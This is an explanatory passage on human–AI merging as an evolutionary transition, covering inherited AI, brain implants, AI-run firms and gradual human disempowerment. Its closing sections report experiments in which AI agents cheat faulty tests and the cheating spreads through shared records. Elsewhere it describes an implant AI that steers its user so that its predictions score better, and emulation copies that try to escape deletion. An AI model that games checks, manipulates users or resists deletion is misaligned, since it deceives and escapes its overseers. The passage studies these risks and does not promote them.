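Rainey says that current language models "broadly fit" the description of persistent AI. Such systems could act like the reeds in the pond, changing which people have the most children without having offspring themselves. The relationship would come closer to a transition if institutions allowed people to reproduce only in conjunction with a particular AI system, although even then only the humans would reproduce.

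Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, classify current systems differently, describing families of AI models as already replicating when companies deploy them, varying through training, and competing for computing power and money. The disagreement is partly about whether copying counts as reproduction when people decide what to copy. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control AI reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. Today's commercial models are closer to the breeder scenario. But cattle also reproduce under human control, so human control alone can't settle whether AI models reproduce.

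The answer makes little difference to Rainey's proposal yet, however, because human–AI pairs are not reproducing by either description. A company that copies a model doesn't produce new users to go with it, and a user's child doesn't receive a copy of that user's AI.

### Would replicating AI evolve to help people?

If AI lineages did reproduce independently, Rainey expects they could come into conflict with humans, who would then need some form of policing or a way to choose their partners. Lo and Zhao modelled when selection would favour AI that helps people. They assume that helping takes resources an AI system could have used to copy itself. A larger or richer human population may benefit all AI lineages, including those that did nothing to help, so this gives helpful lineages no advantage over their competitors.

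AI copies that help people can gain an advantage when systems fail. Copies of one model share software and computers, so a single failure can disable many at once. If people preferentially restore the copies that have helped them, helping works like insurance. In a hypothetical example, two lineages each begin with 1,000 copies. In normal times the helpful lineage doubles and the selfish one triples. Then a failure disables every copy of both, and people preferentially restore the helpful ones.

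| After the failure | Helpful copies | Selfish copies |
|---|---|---|
| People restore only helpful copies | 2,000 | 0 |
| People can't tell them apart and restore half of each | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| All the copies restore themselves | 2,000 | 3,000 |

Selection favours helping only in the top row. In Lo and Zhao's model, this advantage can disappear as AI becomes better at restoring itself, or as the number of AI systems outgrows people's capacity to restore them. People may also stop checking which systems are helpful, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. Even when selection favours some help, it may not favour enough for humans to survive.

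Dependence still offers some protection in the model. If AI can't restore itself, a shrinking human population weakens the AI too, and the AI never drives human numbers to zero. This limits the harm, but it doesn't mean the AI shares people's interests. As with the symbionts that can't live without their hosts, a partner may depend on the other for survival and still gain by exploiting it.

### Who controls what children inherit?

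In the inherited-AI scenario, each copy is tied much more closely to its user because it passes from parent to child and can reach the next generation only if the user has children. If a version of the AI had no other way to spread, reducing its users' family size would not help it spread.

Rainey's main worry about this scenario is interference from outside the pair. A government or a political, cultural or religious group could alter what parents pass on, and so steer people's behaviour towards its own goals. He doubts that the inherited information could ever be free of outside influence.

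This kind of takeover has no close counterpart in symbioses between two organisms. Suppose a government added instructions to every inherited AI that made its users more obedient. The person and the AI might have the same reproductive interests and never come into conflict, but both would be serving the government. Someone who looked only at how well the pair worked together would miss the problem.

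Müller and colleagues worry more about AI that reproduces outside human control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they recommend that AI reproduction stay under complete, centralised human control. This would help prevent independent AI lineages from evolving. But if AI were also passed down within families, whoever held that control would have great power over what children received.

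### Humans as mitochondria

Rainey's 2026 article also warns that the human might not end up in control. In the eukaryotic cell, the nucleus has control and the mitochondria supply energy. Rainey argues that selection on human–AI composites would not depend on where the parts came from. The part best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and information would tend to take control. People could become like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and having created the AI would not protect them.

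In the division of labour that Rainey and Hochberg imagined a year earlier, humans would resemble mitochondria in that they would supply the energy while AI managed the information. But humans would also do the reproducing, whereas a mitochondrion can't even divide without proteins that the nucleus encodes. An AI would have to gain considerable influence over who had children, and when, before people were in a similar position.

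Hochberg takes a calmer view, describing such a transformation as "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening" from an evolutionary perspective, because many earlier transitions involved a loss of autonomy and led to more complex and stable forms. This is compatible with Rainey's warning, since the eukaryotic cell's great success is not evidence of whether a person would want the mitochondrion's role.

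Both biologists treat the outcome as open. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), they find it difficult to predict whether such a transition would be adaptive, and they want people to steer it towards cooperation while keeping human agency. Rainey's 2026 article sets out the conditions for a transition but does not predict that one will happen.

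### Slow families and fast software

Selection on human–AI pairs could work only as fast as people have children. Suppose one woman in ten has an inherited AI that raises her expected number of children from 2 to 2.2, and that mothers pass it on unchanged. After ten generations, or 250 to 300 years, about 22% of women would have it. That is quick by evolutionary standards, but companies now replace AI models within months, so no model would remain unchanged for even one generation.

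A family's AI might keep some inherited features through these upgrades. Parents could pass on stored memories, preferences and instructions for the child to use with a newer model. But selection could act on those features only if their effects on family size stayed similar from one model to the next, which seems unlikely for most of them.

AI products compete for users every day. In Lynch and colleagues' model of symbiosis, rapid turnover inside a host gave exploitative variants more chances to spread before competition between hosts could stop them. AI could have the same problem, because a feature that keeps people using a product can spread to millions of users in weeks, long before anyone could measure its effect on how many grandchildren they have.

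Rainey's argument also needs AI to pass from parents to children, but current AI doesn't spread that way. A company trains one model and gives it to everyone, so a child is likely to use much the same model as the neighbours, whatever the parents used. If all families have the same AI, differences in family size can't favour one AI over another. Personal settings and stored conversations do differ between families, but at present children normally don't inherit them.

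People's habits of using AI are not strictly inherited either. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (Nejad Kourki, 2025) describes the philosopher Kim Sterelny's argument that people learn from many members of their community, not just their parents. A cultural trait often has no clear parent, which makes it hard for selection to build on it over generations. Rainey's law would create a clear line of descent for the AI, but children could still learn how to use it from their friends.

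These objections are strongest against Rainey's 2023 claim that such transitions were "imminently realizable". A government could perhaps introduce the copying rule quickly, but the evolution supposed to follow would take centuries, and the AI would have to remain recognisably the same long enough to take part.

### What selection on the pair would favour

If all these conditions were met and selection acted on human–AI pairs, it would favour whatever led the pairs to leave more descendants, which might not be what people wanted. An AI that talked its users out of contraception could spread even if they regretted the result, while one that made them happier but slightly less likely to have children would become rarer. *Cognition spaces* (2026) raises a similar concern that human–AI pairs could become a unit of selection under pressures "increasingly opaque to human values".

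The AI's interests might not match those of the whole family either. Rainey suggests, from the example of mitochondria, that AI should pass through only one parent, because two parents' systems might otherwise compete to be inherited. But if AI passed only from mothers to children, as mitochondria do, a version that slightly increased daughters' fertility could spread even if it left many sons childless. Passing AI through both parents would make its spread depend on sons having children too, but would bring back the competition.

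### McShea's doubts about human transitions

Rainey's 2023 article appeared in a journal issue about whether human societies are becoming individuals at a higher level. Carmel and colleagues, who introduced the issue, placed McShea's sceptical article, *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality* (2023), last to emphasise how speculative the subject still was. McShea compares human societies with cells, bodies and insect colonies. He doesn't discuss human–AI pairs, but we can apply his four reasons to them.

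McShea argues that a group must be a distinct entity before selection can turn it into an individual. Its parts need to interact more with each other than with outsiders. Human groups often fail this test because people belong to a family, a workplace and several clubs at once. Human–AI pairs would currently fail it too, since one person may use several AI systems and each system serves millions of people.

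He also argues that complex adaptations require groups that reproduce, and that societies mostly just persist or grow. This objection applies well to persistent AI, which can gain users and improve without producing any descendant pairs. Inherited AI would largely escape it, because there could be billions of pairs, many with several offspring. Selection could act far more effectively on them than on a few hundred nations.

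In bodies and the most integrated colonies, the parts also specialise permanently. A liver cell never becomes a nerve cell, but people can change jobs, and they can change AI systems even more easily. Finally, the parts of a higher-level individual tend to lose structures they no longer need, as mitochondria lost genes and some worker ants lost their ovaries. McShea finds little evidence of such losses in humans, though he says there are hardly any data. He notes that a person is still physically able to survive alone in the wild, unlike any of that person's cells.

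By these standards, people are nowhere near the mitochondrion's position. But physical losses would be a late warning sign, because people can learn to depend on AI within one lifetime. Someone who has always relied on an AI to make decisions may find it very hard to stop, without having lost any genes or organs. People could come to depend this way on whichever AI they happened to use, so learned dependence would not by itself cause AIs to be passed down through families.

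### An evolutionary individual need not share a mind

Even if a human and an AI reproduced as a unit, they might not think as one. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) distinguishes evolutionary individuals from cognitive ones. Many biological groups are evolutionary individuals without being cognitive ones, and a person and an AI can become more closely integrated in their thinking without becoming a new unit of selection.

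Shi describes five levels of integration. At the lowest, a person uses AI for a task and could stop without changing how they normally think. At the second, the AI helps to organise or retrieve information, but the person still sets the goals and judges the results. Shi considers this common today. At the third, which is emerging, the person and the AI develop lasting routines in which each regularly responds to the other. At the fourth, they also build shared records that affect what both do later, and each can correct some of the other's mistakes. At the highest, they would jointly maintain memories of events, use them for many purposes and revise them over time in line with the person's goals. Shi classes this as "not established".

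At the highest level, Shi would look for influence in both directions. For instance, a person's recollection might change the AI's record, and the AI's record might change what the person later remembers or infers. The person would also need to be able to correct or reject what the AI had stored. Heavy dependence is not enough to reach this level. A navigation system remains an external aid even when a driver would be lost without it.

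Rainey's inherited device might never meet this standard. A family could pass down an AI for centuries, and selection could make its members unable to live without it, but they might still use it much as a driver uses a navigation system. Conversely, a person whose memory was closely joined to an AI's might have no children, or might pass none of the AI on to them.

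## Connecting brains to AI systems

A brain–computer interface records a person's brain activity and turns it into commands for a machine. Paralysed people already use such devices to work computers. Some of their funders and builders hope that connecting brains to AI will keep humans safe from it, or at least keep them relevant once it surpasses them. Such a link would not make a person and an AI reproduce together, as Rainey's inherited AI might, so it would have to align their interests in some other way.

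### The case for a merge

In *The Merge* (2017), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicts conflict if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be. He would prefer "one team" whose members all care about each other's well-being, and calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He says it could involve electrodes in the brain or just a very close friendship with a chatbot. In June 2025, he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*.

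Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, puts more weight on speed. In an interview with Chinese state television in September 2026, he said that people would communicate too slowly even with a friendly AI. According to 每日经济新闻's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), he put peak human output at about 100 bits per second and communication between computers at a trillion bits per second. He compared an AI talking to a person with a person talking to a tree. Musk said that any technology that lets people communicate faster would improve human-machine alignment. 凤凰网's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026) describes Neuralink's ultimate aim as a symbiosis of humans and AI, but adds that Musk accepts current devices are far slower than the ones he has in mind.

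Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* focuses more on human relevance, arguing that people will struggle to keep their grasp on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine".

None of these arguments explains why the partners would agree once they were joined. Altman's team would avoid conflict because its members cared about each other, but connecting them doesn't make them care. Two sea squirt colonies that fuse share their blood, but one may still take over the other's eggs and sperm. A person could also become less relevant after merging with an AI. If each starts out doing half of the pair's thinking, and the AI's output doubles every year while the person's stays the same, the person is doing only 3% of the thinking after five years.

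### What the devices can do in late 2026

In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. As Vance describes in *The Merge*, a surgeon removed a circle of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement. When Arbaugh thinks about moving a cursor, the electrodes pick up signals from nearby neurons, and software turns them into a command. The implant sends signals from his brain to a computer but none back, so Vance overstates the connection when he writes of AI "fused right into his brain".

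Neuralink had 21 users in January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and the company reported more than 30 in November. That month the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application for approval. Dent (2026) reports in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* that the trial is for people with ALS, a disease that causes progressive paralysis. The implant is still experimental, as Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, and Neuralink can't yet market it.

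Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists active trials of device control and of decoding words from thought. A trial to restore vision, which would involve sending signals into the brain, is still "upcoming". *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man who used a university team's competing implant at home for two years without researchers present and could work full time.

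Altman co-founded another company, Merge Labs, which raised $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, its founders want to reach far more neurons without putting electrodes into brain tissue. Special proteins in the neurons would produce a signal reflecting their activity, and ultrasound would detect it. One founder, Mikhail Shapiro, says ultrasound could also change brain activity. The company's description, which Live Forever Club's *Merge Labs* reproduces, also mentions technology to "transmit and receive" information. The work is at a very early stage. The founders haven't said how the proteins would get into the brain, and BCI.INTEL's *Merge Ultrasound BCI* lists no published human data.

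### Would a faster connection help?

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A fast typist produces about 10 characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's output is around 10 bits per second. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed many human activities in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* and found similar rates for most of them. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure counts only what changes the outcome of a task. For typing, that includes the choice of key but not how hard the typist presses it.

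By this measure, implants now roughly match hands at controlling a cursor. Antipov (2026) reports in *Рекорд мозга* that a Neuralink participant reached 11.32 bits per second, while Tesla North gives 8 to 10 for able-bodied people using a mouse.

Going much further may be difficult. If the limit is how quickly people can decide what to do, a better connection can't remove it. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that communicating through a very advanced Neuralink might be about as fast as a phone call.

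The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a related objection in *Superintelligence* (2014). The eyes already send the brain nearly ten million bits per second, so getting information in isn't the main problem. The brain also has to make sense of it, and extra data wouldn't speed that up. Bostrom thought healthy people could get most of the same benefits from devices outside the body, without the risks of surgery.

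Even a person communicating at 1,000 bits per second, ten times Musk's estimate of the human peak, would still be a billion times slower than the computers in his comparison. If an AI made 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no decisions every second, a person answering at 10 bits per second could control at most 1% of them. At 100 bits per second, the person could control at most 10%. Both limits assume that the person needs no time to think.

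### What would give the AI a stake in its user?

A faster connection helps only if the AI acts on what its user communicates, and that depends partly on who trains it. Some threads in Arbaugh's brain pulled back soon after his operation, which reduced the number of usable channels. R&D World reports that Neuralink restored the lost function by adjusting its software. The fix also shows that a company can change how an implant interprets its user's brain signals long after surgery.

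The AI in future devices may have much more to interpret. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes future AI that can "interpret intent" and adapt to individuals, and OpenAI plans to collaborate with Merge Labs on AI models. Training would align such an AI with whatever its trainers rewarded, which might be improving users' welfare but might also be sales or time spent using the device.

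Many users would probably share one model. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (Miller, Bouchard and colleagues, 2025) describes a single model trained on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and humans, which improved decoding on eight tasks. *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (Łysoń, 2026) reports that Neuralink has collected over 50,000 hours of data from its trial participants and is now using it.

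Sharing a model among many users can make it more accurate, but it also means that the model's survival depends little on any one of them. Suppose a million people each pay $1,000 a year for an implant service. An update earns the company an extra $20 from each user but harms one in 10,000 so badly that they leave. The company gains about $20 million and loses $100,000. The model keeps running for everyone else, so its position is similar to that of a symbiont that can spread between unrelated hosts. Lawsuits or regulators could make the update unprofitable, but that pressure would come from outside the link between user and model.

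A personal model that stopped running when its user died would be more closely tied to her. If it had goals that her death would frustrate, it would have a reason to keep her alive, but not necessarily a reason to respect her choices.

Users who can disconnect have some protection, because a company loses the customers who leave. But the people who benefit most from an implant would find it hardest to give up. By disconnecting, the man with the speech implant would lose his clearest way of talking and perhaps his job. Dependence like his, or like that of the amoebas that came to need their bacteria, is not evidence that the two partners share an interest.

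### An implant that learns to steer

Suppose an implant predicts what its user, Anna, will choose and sets it up in advance to save her some effort. Every evening she either phones a friend or watches videos. Without the implant, she phones on 60 evenings out of 100. The company that makes the implant trains it to make as many correct predictions as possible.

If the implant always predicts a phone call, it is right 60 times. Once it learns to detect Anna's intentions, it is right 80 times, and she benefits. Then an update lets it stimulate her brain slightly, and it gets her to watch videos on 95 evenings. It can now predict videos every time and be right 95 times.

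| Implant | Evenings Anna phones | Correct predictions | Evenings she overrides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts a call | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Detects her intentions | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Steers her towards videos | 5 | 95 | 5 |

Anna overrides the steering implant less often than ever, so its steering seems to match what she wants. She may even say she is happy with it. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because the training rewards changing Anna as much as understanding her. If the company also makes money from videos, it has less reason to look for the problem.

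Neuralink's current implants can't stimulate the brain in this way, but an AI could also steer Anna through what appears on her screen. Altman admitted in 2017 that he found it very hard to resist the algorithms behind social media and the rest of the internet. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover. Even an implant that only reads the brain could make such persuasion more effective, because it would give the AI immediate feedback on what held Anna's attention.

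Researchers could test for steering by turning off the stimulation and suggestions on randomly chosen evenings. If Anna went back to phoning her friend on about 60% of those evenings, the implant had been suppressing a preference she still had. But months of steering might have changed her habits, in which case she would keep watching videos with the implant off. Similarly, sea squirts can keep producing a former partner's offspring after researchers separate the two. To detect such a lasting change, researchers would need a record of Anna's choices before the update and a comparison group whose implants had never steered them.

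### Would the same person survive?

Anna remains the same person when her habits change. In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider considers people who replace or enhance much more of their minds. If a person is a living brain, replacing enough of it with chips would kill her, even if the result behaved just as she had.

Supporters of merging often assume instead that a person is a pattern of memories and ways of thinking, which could continue in a different material. Schneider points out that a radical enhancement would also alter the pattern, so supporters need to explain how much change a person can survive. Copying raises another problem, because two computers that each ran Anna's pattern would soon have different experiences and couldn't both be Anna.

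Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* applies a similar objection to the whole species, arguing that Altman's vision would entail humanity's complete disappearance. These objections apply to the much deeper merger that some proponents hope for, not to an implant that moves a cursor. If the person didn't survive the merger, the conflict would end only because one party no longer existed. It might also be hard to tell when this had happened. Altman himself observes that people rarely notice gradual processes.

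### Could a closer link help people correct an AI?

The best reply to these objections is that a closer link could help people understand an AI and correct its mistakes sooner. An implant might detect reactions such as surprise or doubt, which Zheng and Meister's figure leaves out when they don't affect what a person types. If an AI misunderstood an instruction and began to delete the wrong files, the implant could detect its user's alarm and stop the AI before she reached the keyboard. She wouldn't have to keep up with everything the AI did, because a stop signal needs only one bit.

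Today's implants are poorly suited to merging a brain with an AI system. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. That is enough to control a cursor, but thoughts are spread widely across the brain. Aleph has an interest in making this point because it is developing an ultrasound alternative, but Merge Labs' founders give much the same reason for avoiding electrodes.

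A more serious difficulty is that the signals that help a user correct an AI would also help the AI steer her. An AI that can detect her doubt could stop and check with her, but it could also learn to describe its plans in ways that don't raise doubt, especially if its training penalised interruptions.

An experiment could show which of these happens. Researchers would plant errors in an AI's work and ask people to catch them, some using an implant and others a screen and keyboard. If the implant users caught more errors or caught them sooner, and the AI changed course as a result, that would support the reply. The experiment would have to run through months of updates, because if users interrupted the AI less often, it could be making fewer mistakes or hiding them better. The planted errors would show which, and switching off the AI's suggestions at random would show whether it was also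 steering its users.

Bostrom's objection is easier to test. It would look much weaker if implants with many more electrodes let people perform demanding tasks at well over 10 bits per second, and stronger if performance levelled off near that rate. No such experiment could settle Schneider's question, because people can agree on every measurement of Anna's brain and behaviour and still disagree about whether she survived.

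## Organisations made of people and copies of AI models

A company can join people and AI without connecting anything to anyone's brain. The merged unit would be the whole organisation, whose staff follow shared routines and depend on its success for their wages. AI can take over more and more of those routines.

### Businesses that leave descendants

Businesses vary and compete, but they rarely reproduce. An owner who wants a second firm just like the first has to train new people and rebuild the organisation around them, which is slow and expensive. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey suggests that AI could remove this obstacle:

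1. A firm stores its routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions in a portable AI system.
2. Someone copies the system to a new place, where it recruits and trains new staff. The new firm resembles its parent.
3. Firms that leave more descendants become more common, so market competition acts on people and AI together.
4. Firms choose, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI's routines and decisions.

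Rainey credits Thore Schönfeldt for ideas about business structures. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt describes firms in which people and AI agents work as colleagues. The agents copy themselves to form a new firm, which hires people where it needs them. Schönfeldt expects such firms to outcompete all-human ones once AI is advanced enough, and thinks political and religious organisations might reproduce in the same way. The argument is theoretical, and Schönfeldt calls the results preliminary.

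This route would be much faster than handing AI down through families, because a firm could open a copy of itself within weeks. But only the AI and its routines would pass from parent firm to offspring. The new firm would hire its staff from the local labour market, as a bobtail squid takes up its bacteria from the surrounding water. Schönfeldt argues that belonging to a successful firm raises its members' fitness, but earning a salary is not the same as having children, and an employee's children don't automatically join the firm. Selection could therefore shape how firms treat people without tying people's reproduction to the firm's.

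Selection for compliant staff isn't certain either. Suppose a firm's AI makes 50 bad decisions a year that would each lose $10,000. Staff who often overrule it stop 40 of them but also block 100 good decisions worth $2,000 each. They save the firm $400,000 and cost it $200,000, so firms that keep such staff do better. If a later AI makes only ten bad decisions, and the staff stop eight but still block 100 good ones, they save $80,000 and cost $200,000. Firms with compliant staff would then do better, even though the staff who overruled the AI were right in those eight cases.

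Some employees are already moving into the same position as this imaginary staff. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes an MIT study of more than 20 companies, which found that employees were taking on supervisory roles.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

An organisation doesn't have to reproduce to stop serving the people in it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their economies, states and cultures even if no AI ever tried to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

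1. Large institutions broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People steer institutions deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions also serve people because they can't function without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work instead, institutions lose that reason to serve people, and people's deliberate choices lose force too.
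4. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Problems spread between institutions, as when a rich company uses its money to change the law.
6. People could end up with no meaningful influence, and perhaps without the means to survive.

Being needed gives people leverage, most clearly over governments. Governments rely on citizens to earn the income they tax, to serve as soldiers and police, and to obey most laws voluntarily. Even a dictator has to avoid angering the security forces too much, because they might refuse orders or let someone else take over. If AI companies supplied most of the tax revenue and machines did most of the policing, a government could safely ignore far more people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live largely on income from sources such as oil and can be less responsive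 to their citizens.

About 60% of US economic output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Companies produce what people want largely because people have wages to spend.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that an obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and giving people the money, would make people depend on the state just as it stopped depending on them. Refusing to use AI is also difficult, because a firm that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't.

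In the symbioses described earlier, each partner had leverage because it supplied something the other couldn't do without, but this mutual dependence didn't make their interests the same. If people lost that leverage while their interests still differed from those of the institutions around them, the result would be a takeover, perhaps one that nobody had planned.

### How much is it worth to be needed?

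Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models this loss of leverage as a bargain between people and AI over a fixed stock of resources. Suppose AI makes people four times as productive with whatever resources they have. In the model, they then need 25% of the total to live as well as they did before AI. Suppose they can also do their work on that share. An AI that doesn't care about people will give them no more than it would lose without them:

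| What the AI could produce without people | Largest share it would give them | Could people reach 25%? |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of its full output | 60% | Yes |
| 70% | 30% | Yes |
| 80% | 20% | No |
| 100% | 0% | No |

Making the AI more powerful doesn't change these figures unless it also makes the AI less dependent on people. Mohseni assumes that more power will reduce this dependence, but doesn't derive this from the model. If AI remains a tool, the other party to the bargain is whoever controls it, such as a company's owners.

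Even in the first two rows, people may not get 25%. If they can live and work on 10%, an AI or owner with enough bargaining power may offer little more than that. Workers who can replace each other also undercut each other, so only those who control something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as computer chips, have a strong bargaining position. The ability to impose large losses on the AI could also protect people, but as the AI produces more, a loss of a given size matters less to it.

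Mohseni gives two examples of weaker partners that declined or disappeared once the stronger partner no longer needed them. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do what it had needed them for.

### Would everyone lose power?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson objects that people who no longer earn wages may still own companies. If AI systems earn nothing, all the income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, competition between copies may keep those wages low, and governments can tax the wages. Davidson also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete until they all lost control, especially if they had truthful AI to warn them. He guesses that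 losing control this way, after the technical problem of aligning AI has been solved, is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

I think this is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose power, but it should not reassure most employees and citizens much, because a firm that serves its shareholders perfectly may have no reason to serve its staff. Davidson himself accepts that AI could concentrate wealth and power among very few people.

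He also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people, since human leaders are often selfish or incompetent. He adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors doubts that aligned AI would be enough. The co-author imagines several small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat that represents it faithfully. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might find cleverer ways to threaten each other. The co-author isn't sure whether such problems become easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together.

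*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents, replies that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to continue, but think they may matter less if politicians rely on AI to advise them, write laws and explain what the laws mean.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People may slow or reverse the use of AI because of what they expect it to do, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. This seems right, but the timing matters, because a strike can stop a firm only while it still needs its workers.

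### When do copies share a goal?

The AI in such an organisation may consist of thousands of copies of one model. The copies have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training, much as the cells in a body share the same genes. We might therefore expect the copies to cooperate as those cells do.

But copies of a model have a common interest only if they want the same outcome, such as the success of one company, and not if each simply wants to complete its own task. Suppose the buyer and the seller of a house each use a copy of the same model to negotiate. The buyer tells one copy to get the lowest price, and the seller tells the other to get the highest. The copies' goals are directly opposed, because every $1,000 that one gains for its client is a loss for the other's client.

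*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) examines what copies of an emulation could do if they shared a goal. An emulation is a software model that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do its work. A "superorganism" is a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

A company could save an emulation when it was rested and at its most productive. For each short job, it could start a copy from that saved state and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this could multiply productivity several times, but emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape. Members of a superorganism would accept deletion, so they could do more work with the same computers and outbid other emulations for computing power.

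Deletion would also keep the group's goals the same. The company could thoroughly test the saved emulation's loyalties, then delete each copy before experience changed its loyalties. This resembles the single-cell bottleneck in a body, because every new workforce starts from one tested original and changes in the old workforce disappear.

Emulations would not be willing to die for each other just because they were copies. Shulman suggests that some might feel they survived as long as a very similar copy did, while others might accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future copies would want them to cooperate. If emulation A makes copies B and C and cares about them equally, A will usually do best if B and C care equally about each other. A could therefore train its copies to be less selfish than it was.

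A superorganism might cooperate very well internally and still be dangerous to everyone else. Shulman notes that copies of one saved state could staff a whole army, police force and bureaucracy, perhaps with one copy to watch each of the other residents. These copies could protect a liberal constitution or enforce a permanent dictatorship. He also suggests that rival states could use joint teams of copies to check that both were keeping a treaty. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to intelligent software in general.

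Today's AI models can already start afresh to some extent, since a company can begin each new task with the same weights. But agents that work together often leave code, messages and notes for each other, and these can change how a fresh copy behaves.

### How cheating spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how much a shared record changes agents' behaviour. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail. The instructions told agents not to cheat, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the problem.

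Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The table shows how often its agents cheated in situations from several experiments.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Seeing only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| Seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| Seeing a teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats in the last row, yet about a third of the agents that saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. The work carried no labels, but when honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds.

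Vaid suggests two explanations. The first is that agents may take an accepted cheat as permission. When Vaid told single agents only that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing another agent do so. The second is that the cheat shows agents a method that works, which may explain why some copied it after the reviewer had rejected it.

Neither explanation requires the agents to have a common interest. A student who copies a classmate's answers may be competing with them for a university place. Vaid's agents each worked on a private copy of a problem, and each submission passed or failed separately. Copying a cheat helped an agent pass its own test but did nothing for the teammate who had written it. The results therefore measure how easily behaviour spreads, but not how much one agent would give up to help another.

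The reviewer was also a copy of gpt-5.6-luna. It rejected nearly every cheat, while copies whose job was to pass the tests often cheated. So identical weights didn't give the agents the same aim in practice. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

In one experiment, handing the work to a fresh agent reduced cheating. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. This fits Shulman's idea that resetting copies can stop their behaviour from drifting, provided that the cheat isn't still in the shared record.

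A better test of common interest would let an agent give up its own success so that another agent could succeed. If the agent did this more often for a copy of itself than for a different model, shared weights would seem to matter. None of the conditions Vaid lists makes this comparison.

Agents also behave differently from each other outside such controlled experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that shared a library of mathematical proofs. One agent discovered it could redefine a theorem's symbols to make an unproven claim trivially true, and others found its fake proofs in the library. According to tbreak, about 24% of the agents audited the fakes, warned others or complained, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

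It can also be hard to tell how much of the cheating spread from one agent to another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses OpenAI agents that exchanged ideas on a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may partly have brought together agents that were already misbehaving.

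### Copies that agree with each other but not with people

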